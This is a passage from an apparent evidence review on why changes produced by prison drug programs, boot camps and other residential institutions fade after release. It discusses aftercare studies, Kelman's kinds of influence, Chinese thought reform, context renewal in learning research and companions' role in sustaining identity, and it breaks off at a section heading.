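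*A Multisite Evaluation of Prison-Based Drug Treatment* compared 555 people from therapeutic communities in five prisons with 998 who had received less intensive treatment. After four years, the therapeutic communities had moderately reduced returns to prison, even without aftercare in the community. But the study did not assign people at random, and it adjusted only for drug dependency, age and criminal history.

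Sources disagree about how people got into Crest. Pelissier and colleagues report that half of the eligible volunteers who had not been through Key entered Crest at random, and they call the comparison with ordinary work release the clearest finding in the field. Drug and Alcohol Findings reports that prisoners went to ordinary work release when Crest was full, and that Key graduates had priority. Reviewers at NREPP, a US government registry of treatment programs, describe the assignment as nonrandom. If admission depended on whether a bed was free, and staff didn't choose who filled it, the comparison would be nearly as reliable as one based on random assignment.

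The longest results in NREPP's *Correctional Therapeutic Community for Substance Abusers* cover five years from entry, or four and a half from release. The odds ratio for rearrest was 1.61 in Crest's favor. At that ratio, if police rearrested half of the comparison group, they would rearrest about 38 percent of the Crest group. Crest residents also went 28.8 months before using drugs again, compared with 13.2 months for the comparison group.

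These figures probably overstate Crest's effect somewhat. The Crest group included some people who had already completed Key, and some who had further aftercare. Up to 31 percent of the data were missing, and the researchers did not check whether the people they had lost differed from the rest. NREPP rated the handling of missing data in the rearrest results 0.5 out of 4.

Over the whole follow-up, people from Crest spent more of their time off drugs than the comparison group did, but the difference was concentrated in the first three years. From three to four and a half years after release, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The effect may have worn off, or the comparison group may have caught up, as the early dropouts from Odyssey House did.

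### When aftercare is compulsory

Making aftercare compulsory should prevent people from selecting themselves into it. Illinois required it of everyone who left a prison run entirely as a therapeutic community. Drug and Alcohol Findings' *Doing time on a TC* describes a study that followed more than 4,000 people for over six years. People who went through the community and then aftercare reoffended significantly less than the other groups. Those who went through the community without aftercare did worse than every other group, including people who had never entered the community.

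Aftercare was required, but only about half of the people who left got any, so the group without it was large. Of the rest, some didn't attend and others couldn't find a program. People returning to rural areas were less likely to start aftercare, and less likely to finish it if they did.

The Illinois result therefore has the same weakness as Amity's. If the steadier residents went on to aftercare, aftercare would seem to work very well, and the prison program would seem to do harm without it, even if neither had any effect. The gap between those who completed aftercare and those who didn't would widen further if parole officials could send people back to prison for missing required treatment.

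Pennsylvania's Quehanna boot camp offers a cleaner comparison because graduates couldn't choose whether to receive aftercare. The state added 90 days of residential aftercare to the program, and graduates who received it had significantly lower rearrest rates after six months, one year and two years than graduates who had gone straight to ordinary parole. Both groups had finished the camp, so dropouts don't explain the difference. *How Long After* (Kurlychek, Wheeler and colleagues, 2011) describes the arrangement as a natural experiment, since some graduates got no aftercare, some 30 days and some 90.

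This is some of the best evidence that aftercare itself helps, especially since boot camps alone do so little. Ninety days of supervision could explain much of a difference measured at six months, but less of one measured at two years. However, policing, parole practice or the kind of offender entering the camp may have changed between the earlier and later graduates being compared.

### A lottery at release

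To settle this question, a trial would need to enroll everyone who had finished a prison program and was willing to accept either outcome, then randomly assign half to aftercare and half to ordinary parole on the day they left the institution. It would compare everyone assigned to each group, including people who never turned up for aftercare or left it early. Random assignment would not be hard to justify where places are scarce, because a lottery is a fair way to fill them. Vista, for example, had 40 beds for the graduates of a 200-man unit.

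The closest thing to such a trial took place in Colorado, and Drug and Alcohol Findings' *Randomized trial of a reentry modified therapeutic community for offenders* summarizes it. Researchers randomly assigned 127 men leaving prison, all with both drug and mental health problems, to one of two kinds of residential aftercare. One was a therapeutic community adapted for people with psychiatric problems, with less confrontation and more guidance. The other was a less intensive facility that mainly put men in touch with outside services. A year after release, 19 percent of the men assigned to the therapeutic community were back in prison for new offenses, half the rate in the other group. In the therapeutic community group, 39 percent admitted reoffending, compared with 62 percent in the other group.

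The lottery makes determination an unlikely explanation for that difference. But everyone in the trial got some kind of aftercare, so it shows that one kind worked better than another, not how either compares with none. The Pennsylvania trial at Chester has the same limit, since both of its groups had aftercare. The men in the therapeutic community also stayed there for an average of more than 10 of the 12 months of follow-up. Drug and Alcohol Findings points out that if the residence had worked only by limiting opportunities for crime, the men in the other facility should have reoffended sooner, and there was no sign that they had. Even so, the trial could hardly show how the men behaved once they were living on their own.

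Pooling the existing studies does not settle the question either. The same summary cites one synthesis in which prison therapeutic communities reduced reoffending by about 5 percent without aftercare and about 7 percent with it. In another, compulsory aftercare made only a small difference that could have been chance. These averages combine strong programs with weak ones, and include aftercare that was planned but mostly not delivered, like much of the therapy for New Zealand's academy boys.

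A decisive trial would have to be much larger than Colorado's. Of the men who completed Amity, 28 percent went on to finish Vista. If aftercare lowered the return rate of those who finished it by 30 points, as in the rough estimate above, the rate for everyone offered a place would fall by only about 8 points, for example from 75 percent to 67. Researchers would need about 500 men in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that small.

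The study would also have to run for years after the last resident had left aftercare. If the aftercare group offended less in the first year but at the same rate as the other group after that, aftercare would have worked mainly as a longer period of supervision. If the aftercare group was still offending less in the third and fourth years, when its members were no longer supervised, that would be good evidence that the change had lasted. If researchers also assigned places in the prison program by lottery, they could compare people who received both prison treatment and aftercare, only prison treatment, only aftercare, or neither. They could then find out whether aftercare preserves gains made in prison or would help people just as much without the prison program.

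## Do residents come to believe, or only comply?

Some residents come to believe what a program teaches them, but heavy pressure seems to change what people say and do more than what they believe. Much of the evidence comes from an extreme case, the Westerners whom China imprisoned in the early 1950s and tried to convert to Communism. Almost all of them confessed to something, yet very few still held the new beliefs a few years after they got home. Boot camps and therapeutic communities are much milder, and studies of them rarely separate residents who were convinced from those who only complied.

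### Three ways to accept influence

A resident can give up drugs inside a program for different reasons. In *Compliance, identification, and internalization*, the social psychologist Herbert Kelman (1958) distinguished three. In compliance, a person does what others want to earn a reward or their approval, or to avoid punishment. In identification, he takes on their views to maintain a relationship that is part of how he sees himself, such as loyal membership in a group. In internalization, he adopts a belief because it fits values he already has.

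Kelman started with only two categories, public conformity and private acceptance. He added a third, identification, partly because of reports about prisoners in China (Kelman, 1961, *Processes of Opinion Change*). The prisoners seemed to have changed their beliefs rather than just conformed, but the new beliefs stayed separate from the rest of their values and needed constant support from other people.

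To test the distinction, Kelman played recorded interviews about the Supreme Court's 1954 decision on school segregation to Black college freshmen. Each student heard one of four speakers: one with power over rewards and punishments, one the students would want a connection with, a credible expert, or one with none of these advantages. The students then gave their opinions on three questionnaires. The speaker could see their answers to only one of them. Of the other two, one reminded the students of him and one did not.

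Kelman (2006) reports in *Interests, Relationships, Identities* that the results matched his predictions. The powerful speaker's influence depended on whether he could see the answers, and the attractive speaker's influence depended on whether students were reminded of him. The credible speaker's influence depended on neither.

Applied to people leaving a residential program, the theory makes these predictions:

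| Why the resident changed | When the new conduct appears | What to expect after release |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | When someone who can reward or punish him may find out | It lasts as long as supervision does |
| Identification | When he is thinking of himself as a member of the group | It lasts while he keeps his ties to the program, then fades |
| Internalization | When a situation involves the values behind it | It can last among strangers, though other desires may win |

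These predictions are hard to test on people who never fully leave, such as Synanon graduates with staff jobs or people in aftercare. If aftercare sustains identification, it should help while it lasts and for some time afterwards, but the benefit should eventually shrink. Results from Delaware's Crest program roughly fit this pattern, though not necessarily for that reason.

Kelman's experiment used a recording to change students' opinions on one issue, whereas a therapeutic community spends months trying to change how people live. Kelman also doesn't claim that people always act on beliefs they have internalized. A man can sincerely want to stay off heroin and still use it when he is miserable and a friend offers him some, so a relapse wouldn't prove that he had been pretending.

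An institution may also have little reason to aim for internalization. People who only comply need constant watching, while people who have internalized a group's values judge its orders by those values and may refuse them. Kelman argues that identification is more useful for social control than either compliance or internalization, because it produces obedience with less surveillance and fewer questions. A program could therefore run very smoothly even if the change it produces in residents depends on the program.

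### Why strong pressure can leave beliefs unchanged

In an earlier experiment, published in 1953, Kelman had seventh-grade students listen to a talk that contradicted their views on comic books, then write essays giving their opinions. He pushed some students hard to agree with the speaker by offering an attractive reward they were sure to get, and left others much freer to choose. The students under more pressure agreed more often in their essays, but questionnaires before and after the talk showed that the freer students had changed their minds more.

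One explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when what they do conflicts with what they believe. *Cognitive Dissonance* describes Leon Festinger and Merrill Carlsmith's best-known experiment, in which people who had not enjoyed taking part agreed to say that they had. Those paid $20 could tell themselves that they had lied for the money, but those paid $1 had a much weaker excuse and persuaded themselves that they had enjoyed it.

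Threats seem to work in a similar way. Aronson and Carlsmith, in *Effect of the Severity of Threat on the Devaluation of Forbidden Behavior*, told 22 preschool children not to play with a toy they liked, and threatened them with either mild or severe punishment. None of the children played with it, according to the textbook chapter *Changing Attitudes by Changing Behavior*. But the mildly threatened children then said they liked the toy less than before, and significantly less than the severely threatened children did. A severe threat is enough to explain to a child why he is leaving the toy alone, but a child facing a mild threat has to find another reason, and may decide that the toy isn't much fun.

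Freedman (1965), in *Long-term behavioral effects of cognitive dissonance*, examined whether this change lasts. He told children not to play with a very desirable toy, using either a mild or a severe threat, and left them alone with it. Several weeks later, he gave the children who had obeyed another chance to play with it, without the threat. This resembles leaving an institution on a small scale, because the temptation remains after the threat of punishment is gone.

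*Changing Attitudes by Changing Behavior* reports that the effect of the mild threat lasted for weeks and describes it as a change in how much the children liked the toy, but Freedman designed his study to measure whether they would play with it. His result may also be partly due to which children remained in each group. If more children disobeyed the mild threat than the severe one, the mild group would have lost the children who found the toy hardest to resist, much as a boot camp study loses its dropouts. The remaining children would then have resisted the toy more on the second test even if the threat had no lasting effect.

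Dissonance also doesn't fully explain the comic book experiment. The freer students changed their minds more even when they had written essays disagreeing with the speaker and so had no false statement to justify. Pressure may also have made the other students resentful, or made them think about the reward instead of the argument.

According to FORRT's *Cognitive Dissonance*, researchers soon came to think that dissonance changes attitudes only when people feel they have a choice, although rival theories later challenged the original account. If choice does matter, boot camps are poorly suited to changing beliefs, because the threat of a longer sentence gives inmates ample reason to obey. Joining voluntarily may not help much, since an inmate who signs up to leave prison sooner also has an outside reason to obey. New Zealand's compulsory academy orders leave even less choice.

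Simply reducing the pressure may not work, because a mild threat can have this effect only on people who obey it. Someone addicted to heroin may need a stronger reason to stop than a child needs to leave a toy alone, and a program that is too gentle may lose most of its residents in the first month. The ideal would be just enough pressure to get people to behave differently, but an experiment with toys can't show how much that is.

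### Prisoners of thought reform

After the Communists took power in China in 1949, they set out to remake people's beliefs through a program they called thought reform. An American journalist named it "brainwashing." Most of the people who went through it were Chinese, but the government also used it on Western missionaries, students, doctors and businessmen it had imprisoned, often on suspicion of spying.

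The Communist prison program had two main parts, confession and re-education. WNYC's *Symposium on Communist Brainwashing* describes a session called the "struggle," in which a prisoner sat in the middle of his cell while his cellmates, who were working toward their own release, circled him and shouted denunciations. After months of this, an official might suddenly treat him kindly and encourage him to confess. The circle of accusers resembles Synanon's Game, but a Synanon resident could walk out. Guards could put a prisoner who refused to confess in handcuffs and ankle chains.

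The psychiatrist Lifton interviewed 25 Westerners in Hong Kong after China expelled them, and later followed up on what had become of them (*Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism*, 1961). He considered only one, a Jesuit he calls Father Simon, a truly successful convert. Among the scores of other former prisoners he heard about, there were only one or two more.

Three or four years after release, few of the 25 former prisoners believed in Communism, and most were harsher about it than they had been before prison. But thought reform had other lasting effects on most of them. Many still struggled with fear and guilt from their imprisonment, and with ideas their captors had taught them. They also consistently said they had benefited in some ways, for example by becoming more confident and more sensitive to other people's feelings. Lifton compares this to the sense of well-being people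 sometimes have after surviving other severe stress.

Schein, Schneier and Barker came to similar conclusions in *Coercive Persuasion* (1961). Schein had interviewed American soldiers returning from prison camps in the Korean War. He found that the Chinese had been good at controlling the prisoners and getting some to collaborate, but that most of the collaboration involved no change of belief. He and his colleagues then studied 15 American civilians three to five years after they had gone through thought reform in Chinese prisons. They sought out people who had either changed or successfully resisted, so their sample can't show what share of prisoners changed, but it is more useful for showing what the changes were like.

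Some prisoners signed confessions that they knew were false or exaggerated, and went home more hostile to Communism than before. Others came home praising their captors and condemning the "imperialistic warmongering" West, and sounded to listeners like a broken record. Within a year at most, this second group began to compare what they had learned in prison with other information and to feel that the Chinese had forced the ideas on them, and some became very angry. The beliefs they brought home fit Kelman's description of identification well. He writes that such beliefs can be rigid and stereotyped and, in extreme cases, almost "like a foreign body" inside a person.

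A very small number kept their new outlook. On their release, they had seemed calmer than the people who repeated slogans, and they relied less on Communist jargon. Years later they still worried about being selfish. They felt uneasy about small luxuries, cared more about poor people, and avoided old friends who now seemed frivolous. They were very critical of American politics and economics and had perhaps moved somewhat to the left, but Schein and colleagues found no sign that they had become loyal to the Chinese Communists.

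These former prisoners kept a concern for others that they could reconcile with their consciences, but gave up obedience to the Party. This is what internalization should look like, because people who internalize an idea usually adapt it to values they already have.

Schein and colleagues thought that people were more likely to change if they already tended to feel guilty about their privileges. One prisoner remembered leaving a friend's house in China one morning and finding a man who had starved to death outside. At the time he had mostly been annoyed that it spoiled his day. In prison he came to see this as proof of his selfishness, and the memory helped convince him that he was guilty of worse. The accusation had force because it started from something he had done and was ashamed of. People also seemed easier to convince if they were politically inexperienced, or if they had seen only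 the Communist army's disciplined soldiers and not how the Party governed afterwards. The researchers offer these explanations as hypotheses, which is appropriate given that they had only 15 cases.

Father Simon, the one convert in the other study, looks less like a case of internalization. Lifton says Simon had narrowed his outlook and constantly protected himself from experiences that might upset his beliefs. His conversion had lasted for years, but it might not have survived more contact with people who disagreed.

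The Westerners went home to countries where almost everyone rejected what they had learned in prison. That alone could have changed their minds back, so their reversal doesn't show that thought reform failed because it used too much force. Following people who stayed in China would be a better test. Lifton interviewed 15 Chinese who had gone through the program or something close to it, but all of them had left for Hong Kong, and he calls them thought reform failures. Their interviews can't show how many of those who stayed became sincere believers, or how many only learned to sound like believers.

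### Learning the right answers

Prisoners in China became good at sounding reformed. One told Schein and colleagues that he prepared answers hours in advance in case his cellmates asked what he was thinking. He said everyone else was acting too, because they had to. A priest named Bonnichon kept his eyes lowered, as the rules required, but refused to bow his head. He believed that keeping this bit of dignity helped him resist.

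Residents of a therapeutic community can also gain privileges by learning the expected answers. After a few months, an observant resident will know which account of his addiction the group accepts and which one gets him another hour of criticism. If he gives the accepted account, he may have come to understand himself better, or he may just have learned what to say. Staff have trouble telling which, because he would say the same things in either case.

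People who start by pretending can also come to believe. One prisoner in China invented an organization and confessed to working for it because he thought a confession would get him released, but it didn't. He despised himself for lying, and over time he confessed and took it back three or four times. Schein and colleagues suggest that he couldn't bear to think he had been weak enough to lie just to stop the pressure, so he began to believe that he really was a spy. When he reached Hong Kong, he said that he had known he was guilty from the start, and that "in order to gain self-respect one has to confess."

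His case complicates the idea that strong pressure protects people's beliefs by giving them an excuse for complying. He had a very good excuse, but he didn't accept it because he had thought of himself as a man who would hold out. A prisoner who expected less of himself might have told the same lie and forgotten about it.

Some prisoners also felt guilty about deceiving their cellmates, even though they knew the cellmates were acting too. Schein and colleagues think this guilt made them more willing to accept other accusations. But one man, who thought of his cellmates as abstractions rather than people he knew, hardly minded deceiving them and could apparently keep acting for as long as necessary without being affected. On this evidence, acting reformed is more likely to change someone who cares about the people he is acting for. A therapeutic community, where residents often become close,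 would then have a better chance of changing people than a boot camp, where inmates perform for a drill instructor they may dislike. But the change would also depend on those particular relationships, which is the weakness of identification.

One prisoner worried that lying would eventually confuse him about the truth. In three and a half years he had one honest conversation, at night while the others were asleep. A cellmate whispered that he was innocent and asked whether he should invent a crime so the authorities would release him. The first prisoner told him to stick to the truth, "otherwise you are going to get confused."

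Most studies of boot camps and therapeutic communities can't show whether residents were acting, had come to believe what they were taught, or had moved from one to the other. Inmates who fill out an attitude questionnaire shortly before graduation are still in the institution and may suspect that staff will see their answers. Kelman's three kinds of influence look alike in that setting, so the improved attitudes that boot camp studies often report could be sincere, tied to the role of inmate, or false.

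Arrest records don't settle whether residents believe or only comply. A man who avoids drugs because his parole officer tests him every week has the same clean record as a man who no longer wants them. Their records may only start to differ when the testing stops, and many studies end before then.

Researchers could borrow Kelman's method by randomly dividing residents near the end of a program into two groups, telling one that staff would read their answers and letting the other answer anonymously. If the anonymous answers were much less favorable, many residents were probably complying. An outsider could question both groups again a year or two after supervision ended, without mentioning the program at first. If people's old views came back only at this later point, identification would be the likelier explanation, although new experiences could also have changed their minds.

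The study would also have to use drug tests and arrest records to check what people did. Some former residents would probably be using drugs even though they still held the program's views and no longer had a reason to pretend, so a lack of belief would not explain their drug use.

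## Why does behavior learned in one setting fail to appear in another?

New behavior becomes tied to the cues and rewards of the place where people learn it. When they leave, those cues and rewards are gone, and the behavior may stop. This can happen whether a resident sincerely believes what the program taught him or only complied with it. Animal experiments support this explanation well, but studies of people support it less fully. The explanation also implies that a change of place can end bad habits.

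### Cues and rewards

Behavior is under stimulus control when it appears with a particular cue and rarely without it. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes rats that could earn food by pressing a lever, but only while a tone was playing. They learned to press 30 to 40 times a minute during the tone and no more than 10 times a minute without it.

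In a boot camp, the drill instructor's voice cues the behavior, and an earlier release rewards it. At home, nobody shouts at a former inmate to get out of bed at five, and he gains little by doing it. A habit that has lost only its reward should continue for a while and then fade, but one that has lost its cue may never appear. The Campbell review found no early benefit of boot camps that later wore off, which fits a missing cue somewhat better than a missing reward. But a habit that faded within weeks would usually have disappeared before researchers first checked.

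Institutions use drill to make good conduct automatic, and automatic behavior may be especially hard to carry into a new setting. Researchers test whether a rat presses a lever for food out of habit by separately pairing the food with a drug that makes the rat sick. A rat whose pressing is goal-directed then stops, while a rat acting out of habit keeps pressing for food it would refuse to eat. Bouton reports that habits depend more on the place where the rat learned them than goal-directed actions do.

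Predictable rewards seem to encourage habits. Rats that could earn food every time a tone played formed a habit, while rats that could earn it during only half of the tones kept pressing to get the food. (When the cue was a lever sliding into the box, both groups formed habits.) A boot camp's fixed timetable and immediate punishments may therefore be good at producing habits that inmates lose when they leave. Results in rats may not apply to people, but this finding is a reason to doubt that more repetition would make the camps' effects last.

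### Train and hope

Generalization is the appearance of learned behavior outside the setting where it was learned. In *An Implicit Technology of Generalization* (1977), the psychologists Trevor Stokes and Donald Baer complained that most researchers changed a behavior in one place and then only checked whether it appeared elsewhere, an approach they called "train and hope." They thought trainers should plan for generalization as carefully as they plan the training.

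A little planning might be enough to make a behavior carry over to new people. In a 1974 study, Stokes, Baer and a colleague taught institutionalized children with intellectual disabilities to wave hello. Children taught by one trainer rarely waved to anyone else. After a second trainer joined in, most of them began waving to more than 20 staff members who had never taught them.

Several of Stokes and Baer's remedies would be easy to adapt to a residential program:

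| Remedy | What trainers do | How a residential program might use it |
|---|---|---|
| Train sufficient exemplars | Teach the behavior with several people and in several places | Residents practice refusing drugs with many people, in town as well as in the house |
| Program common stimuli | Bring parts of the outside world into training | Relatives join sessions before the resident goes home |
| Use natural maintaining contingencies | Teach behavior that ordinary life already rewards | Residents learn a trade that local employers pay for |
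| Use indiscriminable contingencies | Make it hard to tell when a reward will come | Staff praise good work at unpredictable times |
| Mediate generalization | Give people something they can take with them, such as a rule | Residents learn what to tell themselves when a friend offers drugs |
| Modify sequentially | Check each new setting, and train again where the behavior fails | Aftercare staff work on problems at home as they appear |

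Most boot camps use few of these remedies. Inmates practice saluting and marching in front of instructors they will never see again, and almost nobody outside the Army rewards those behaviors. Delaware's Crest program, whose residents took outside jobs, followed the remedies more closely and had better results, although that is only one possible reason for the difference.

Behavior analysts still use the 1977 list. *Generalization and Maintenance of Prosocial Skills* (2026), a review of research on teaching social skills, sorts studies by the list's nine strategies, including "train and hope". But much of the evidence behind the list comes from children and people with disabilities learning small, specific skills, such as waving to more than one nurse. Resocialization programs attempt harder changes, such as getting a man to refuse heroin from an old friend.

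### When the old habit comes back

A program also has to stop old behavior from returning. Psychologists call it extinction when a behavior fades because it no longer earns its reward, and renewal when that behavior returns after a change of place.

In *Renewal after the extinction of free operant behavior*, Bouton, Todd and colleagues (2011) taught rats to press a lever for food in one box, context A. They then withheld the food until the rats had mostly stopped pressing. Some rats did this second stage in the same box and others in a different one, context B. Finally, the researchers tested the rats, still without food, both in the box where they had stopped pressing and in another box.

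Rats that had learned in A and given up in B started pressing again when they returned to A. Pressing also recovered when rats learned in A, gave up in B and went to a third box, C, and when they learned and gave up in A and then moved to B. Researchers name these designs by the order of the boxes:

| Design | Habit learned in | Habit stopped in | Tested in | A human parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
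| ABA | A | B | A | A resident returns to the neighborhood where he used drugs |
| ABC | A | B | C | A resident moves to a new town |
| AAB | A | A | B | Someone gives up drugs where he used them, then moves away |

The rats still knew how to get food, but they had learned that pressing didn't produce it in one particular box. *Why Behavior Change is Difficult to Sustain* (Bouton, 2014) extends the point to punishment and to rewards for abstinence or for doing something else. All of these tend to inhibit the old behavior without erasing it, so it could return in the same way when a program relies on them.

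Old behavior seems most likely to return in the place where it was learned. In *Comparing ABA, AAB, and ABC Renewal of Appetitive Pavlovian Conditioned Responding*, rats learned to respond to a signal for alcohol or sugar, then unlearned the response. When they had unlearned it in a second place, it returned if they went back to the first, but only some rats responded again in a third. It did not return in rats that had learned and unlearned it in one place and then moved. In *Renewal of spatial response distributions in rats*, a 2026 study, rats that went back to the first place resumed their old pattern of pressing several levers, but only briefly. They found no food there, whereas a man who returns to heroin gets the drug, so his relapse could easily last longer.

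A residential program may not even produce extinction. The rats pressed the lever repeatedly and got nothing, but a resident who has no access to heroin never learns to expect nothing from it, because the drug would still work.

*Minding the Gap* discusses a related problem in cue exposure treatment, in which drug users repeatedly face reminders of the drug without taking it. Most of the animal research behind the treatment also extinguished drug seeking itself. The article suggests that this mismatch may be why the research has not led to better treatment.

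### Does renewal happen in people?

Researchers have found renewal in people, most often in experiments on fear. According to *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models*, exposure therapy, in which patients face what they fear until the fear subsides, also works less well after a change of setting. But *Enhanced Discriminative Fear Learning of Phobia-Irrelevant Stimuli in Spider-Fearful Individuals* used virtual reality to change people's surroundings and found no renewal, possibly because the stages of the experiment followed one another so quickly.

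The largest set of clinical cases comes from a hospital clinic in Iowa that treats aggression, self-injury and other severe behavior, mainly in children. If a child hits people to get out of schoolwork, for example, therapists might teach the child to ask for a break instead. In *Renewal of challenging behavior in an intensive outpatient clinic*, Aggarwal, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) reviewed the records of 98 patients and found 749 occasions when the therapist, the room or the task had changed but the rewards had not. They counted renewal when the behavior was more frequent in at least one of the next three sessions than in any of the five sessions before the change.

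By this rule, renewal followed 25 percent of the changes, and 70 of the 98 patients had it at least once. Renewal followed a new task slightly more often than a new person or place, but the differences could have been due to chance. A looser rule, based on only the previous two sessions, raised the overall figure to 40 percent.

Renewal appeared after a quarter of the changes, but some of these cases were probably ordinary bad sessions, since a child's behavior varies from one five-minute session to the next anyway. If it varied purely at random, with no ties, the worst of eight sessions would be among the last three 37.5 percent of the time. Ties would lower that percentage, and they must have been common, since a successfully treated child often has several sessions with no outbursts. Counting the same pattern at times when nothing had changed would show how many of the apparent renewals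 were ordinary bad sessions.

There is some sign that the effect is real, because the behavior that returned was still above its earlier average in the fourth and fifth sessions, which weren't used to decide what counted as renewal. It was declining by then, and Aggarwal and colleagues think setbacks can stay brief if treatment continues properly in the new setting. That is encouraging for aftercare, but most of these patients were children, and the clinic treated them for only two or three weeks. The study can't show how often an adult's drug habit returns when he goes home after a year away.

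### Teaching-Family homes

The Teaching-Family homes for juvenile offenders were less isolated than a boot camp. A married couple, called teaching parents, lived with a small group of youths in an ordinary house. The youths earned points for good behavior, exchanged them for privileges, and helped set the rules at a daily family conference. They went to local schools and visited their own families on weekends, so they practiced their new behavior among people they would still know after they left.

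*Evaluation of Teaching-Family (Achievement Place) Group Homes for Juvenile Offenders* (Kirigin, Braukmann and colleagues, 1982) compared 13 Teaching-Family homes with nine other group homes. During their stay, fewer of the Teaching-Family youths had alleged criminal offenses on record, and they had fewer such offenses. In the year after the youths left, none of the differences between the two groups was statistically significant.

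The learning account predicts this result, since the youths no longer had the points or the teaching parents after they left. The ratings of New Zealand's academy boys similarly rose in residence and partly fell back at home. But researchers had not assigned the youths to homes at random, and 22 homes are too few to rule out a modest lasting benefit. The teaching parents may also have handled some offenses themselves that staff elsewhere would have reported to the police, which would make the difference during residence look too large.

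Wolf, Braukmann and Ramp, who helped develop the model, argued in 1987 that serious delinquency might be more like a lasting disability than something a short program could cure, and that some youths might need a supportive family setting for years. Dederich had reached much the same conclusion about addicts, though Synanon's solution was to keep them for life.

### The Fairweather lodge

The psychologist George Fairweather tried moving psychiatric patients out of the hospital together, so that they kept their group setting. At a veterans' hospital in Palo Alto, California, he had organized patients into small groups that made decisions and solved problems together. These patients did better on the ward than others and left sooner, but they were about as likely to come back. Fairweather suspected that they lost their gains because the hospital sent the members of each group home separately.

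In the 1960s, Fairweather moved patients together into a former motel, which he called a lodge. They ran the house and a janitorial and gardening business, and staff gradually withdrew. *Community Life for the Mentally Ill* (Fairweather, Sanders and colleagues, 1969) compares 75 patients who went to the lodge with 75 similar patients who got the usual help after discharge. After six months, about 65 percent of the lodge group were living outside the hospital, compared with 27 percent of the others. Half of the lodge group worked full time, compared with 3 percent of the others.

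These differences are very large, but they show how people behaved in a new setting built around them. The employment figure partly measures the lodge itself, because the lodge provided the jobs. A member too ill to work quickly could stay on a crew that made allowances an ordinary employer might not make.

The lodge closed after nearly three years, and employment among its former members seems to have dropped sharply. If so, either they had not become able to hold ordinary jobs or ordinary employers would not hire them. The learning account doesn't distinguish between these explanations. The lodge had solved the problem of moving from hospital to town, but its members faced a second move when it closed. It also had an advantage that most programs lack, because nobody had to leave on a fixed date while it was open.

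### Heroin in Vietnam

In 1971 American officials feared that soldiers addicted to heroin in Vietnam would remain addicted at home. The military began testing soldiers' urine before they left Vietnam and held back those who tested positive until they had gone through a short detoxification. The sociologist Lee Robins then followed up Army enlisted men who had returned that September. *How Permanent Was Vietnam Drug Addiction?* (Robins, Davis and Nurco, 1974) reports that fewer than 1 percent had been addicted to narcotics before they went. Almost half had tried heroin or opium in Vietnam, and about 20 percent said they had become addicted there.

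Most of the addicted men recovered when they came home. Only about 5 percent became addicted again within ten months, and 12 percent did within three years, including those addicted only briefly, according to Robins's later review, *Vietnam Veterans' Rapid Recovery from Heroin Addiction* (1993). Interviewers also collected urine samples, so the men were not merely hiding their drug use. About half of the men who had been addicted in Vietnam used narcotics again at home, but most of them did not become addicted again.

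Nearly all of Vaillant's patients from the Lexington prison hospital, by contrast, relapsed. They generally went back to the places where they had used heroin, as in the ABA design. The soldiers had both used it and stopped in Vietnam, then moved thousands of miles from their barracks, fellow users and dealers, as in the AAB design, where renewal is weakest.

But the soldiers' lives changed in other ways. Heroin in Vietnam was cheap and pure enough to smoke, while at home it was weak, expensive and usually injected. The men were also no longer in a war. And they were a broad mix of soldiers, most of whom had never been addicted before, whereas many of the Lexington patients had been addicted for years. Robins's study can't separate the loss of old cues from these differences, but it shows that most people addicted in one setting can stop when they leave it, usually without long treatment.

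Leaving a setting can therefore end bad habits as readily as good ones. This may be another reason residents give up drugs so quickly when they enter a program. A heroin user who moves into a therapeutic community also leaves the people and places he associated with the drug, and he might have stopped for a while in any place where he couldn't easily get it. Unlike the soldiers, though, he usually returns to those people and places when he leaves the program.

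### What the account leaves unexplained

The learning account can explain too much, since it would have fit either outcome for the soldiers. *Minding the Gap* reports that learned responses carry over readily to new places, while extinction stays tied to the place where it happened. That would have explained a relapse at home. Bouton reports that habits weaken when the setting changes, which explains why the soldiers didn't relapse. Both findings can be right about different kinds of learning, but anyone applying them to a heroin habit has to decide beforehand which kind it is.

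"Context" is also a very flexible idea. Aggarwal and colleagues point out that it might include room temperature, noise next door, hunger or the effects of a drug. They may be right, but some feature of a person's surroundings has always changed. A researcher can look back at any relapse and find a cue that might have caused it, or at any success and find one that might have carried over.

The hardest cases for this account are people who keep new habits where nobody rewards them, such as the Odyssey House graduates or the few former prisoners of the Chinese who kept their new outlook. Those prisoners chose company that suited their beliefs. A learning theorist could say that these people carried their cues with them, as a rule or a new idea of themselves. That is probably true, but it doesn't explain why other prisoners who went through the same program soon dropped its ideas.

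## What do companions, neighborhoods and reputation do to a new identity?

People probably keep a new identity more easily when those around them treat it as real, and lose it more easily among people who knew the old one. Sociologists have argued this since at least the 1960s, but it is hard to test because people mostly choose their own company. Some of the best evidence comes from Louisiana, where parolees who couldn't go home because of a hurricane returned to prison less often. This is clearer evidence for the benefit of leaving old surroundings than for the benefit of finding new companions.

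### Saul among the Christians

Berger and Luckmann (1966), in *The Social Construction of Reality*, argue that people need others to help them stay sure of who they are. Family and close friends matter most, but everyone else contributes too. A best friend's opinion outweighs a barber's, but ten acquaintances who agree may begin to outweigh the friend. Most of this help is so ordinary that nobody notices it. For example, a wife who tells her husband to have a good day at the office confirms his identity as someone who works there.

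In *The Social Construction of Reality*, Peter Berger and Thomas Luckmann call the people and conversations that keep a belief credible its "plausibility structure." Their main example is Saul of Tarsus, who became the apostle Paul after a vision on the road to Damascus. Saul could have the vision alone, but he could remain Paul only among Christians who recognized him as Paul. They write that "to have a conversion experience is nothing much" and that the hard part is continuing to take it seriously.

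On this account, a group can remake someone only by becoming his whole world for a while. He needs guides he depends on emotionally, as a child depends on parents, and a story that explains his old life as a mistake. He also has to stay away from the people he used to know, especially at first. Later he can deal cautiously with outsiders, but old friends are still dangerous because they will reject his new identity and say, "Come off it, Saul." Synanon avoided this problem by expecting members to stay for life, but most programs send residents straight back to their old friends.

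Berger and Luckmann also explain why a short program might change so little. A recruit doing brief military service assumes from the start that he will return to civilian life, so he never has to give up his civilian identity. An inmate with a 90-day boot camp term could reason the same way.

Berger and Luckmann are gloomier than Kelman, who thought that a belief someone had made his own could last among strangers. They imagine a Catholic living for years among people of another faith. He can pray and still call himself a Catholic, but they expect his faith to become hollow unless he meets other Catholics. They support this with illustrations, not data, and a defender of the theory could easily explain away a Catholic whose faith stayed strong by pointing to his prayers or his letters from home. The useful part of the theory is its testable prediction that people whose companions support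 a change should keep it longer than people who changed in the same way but lack that support.

### What the released inmate keeps

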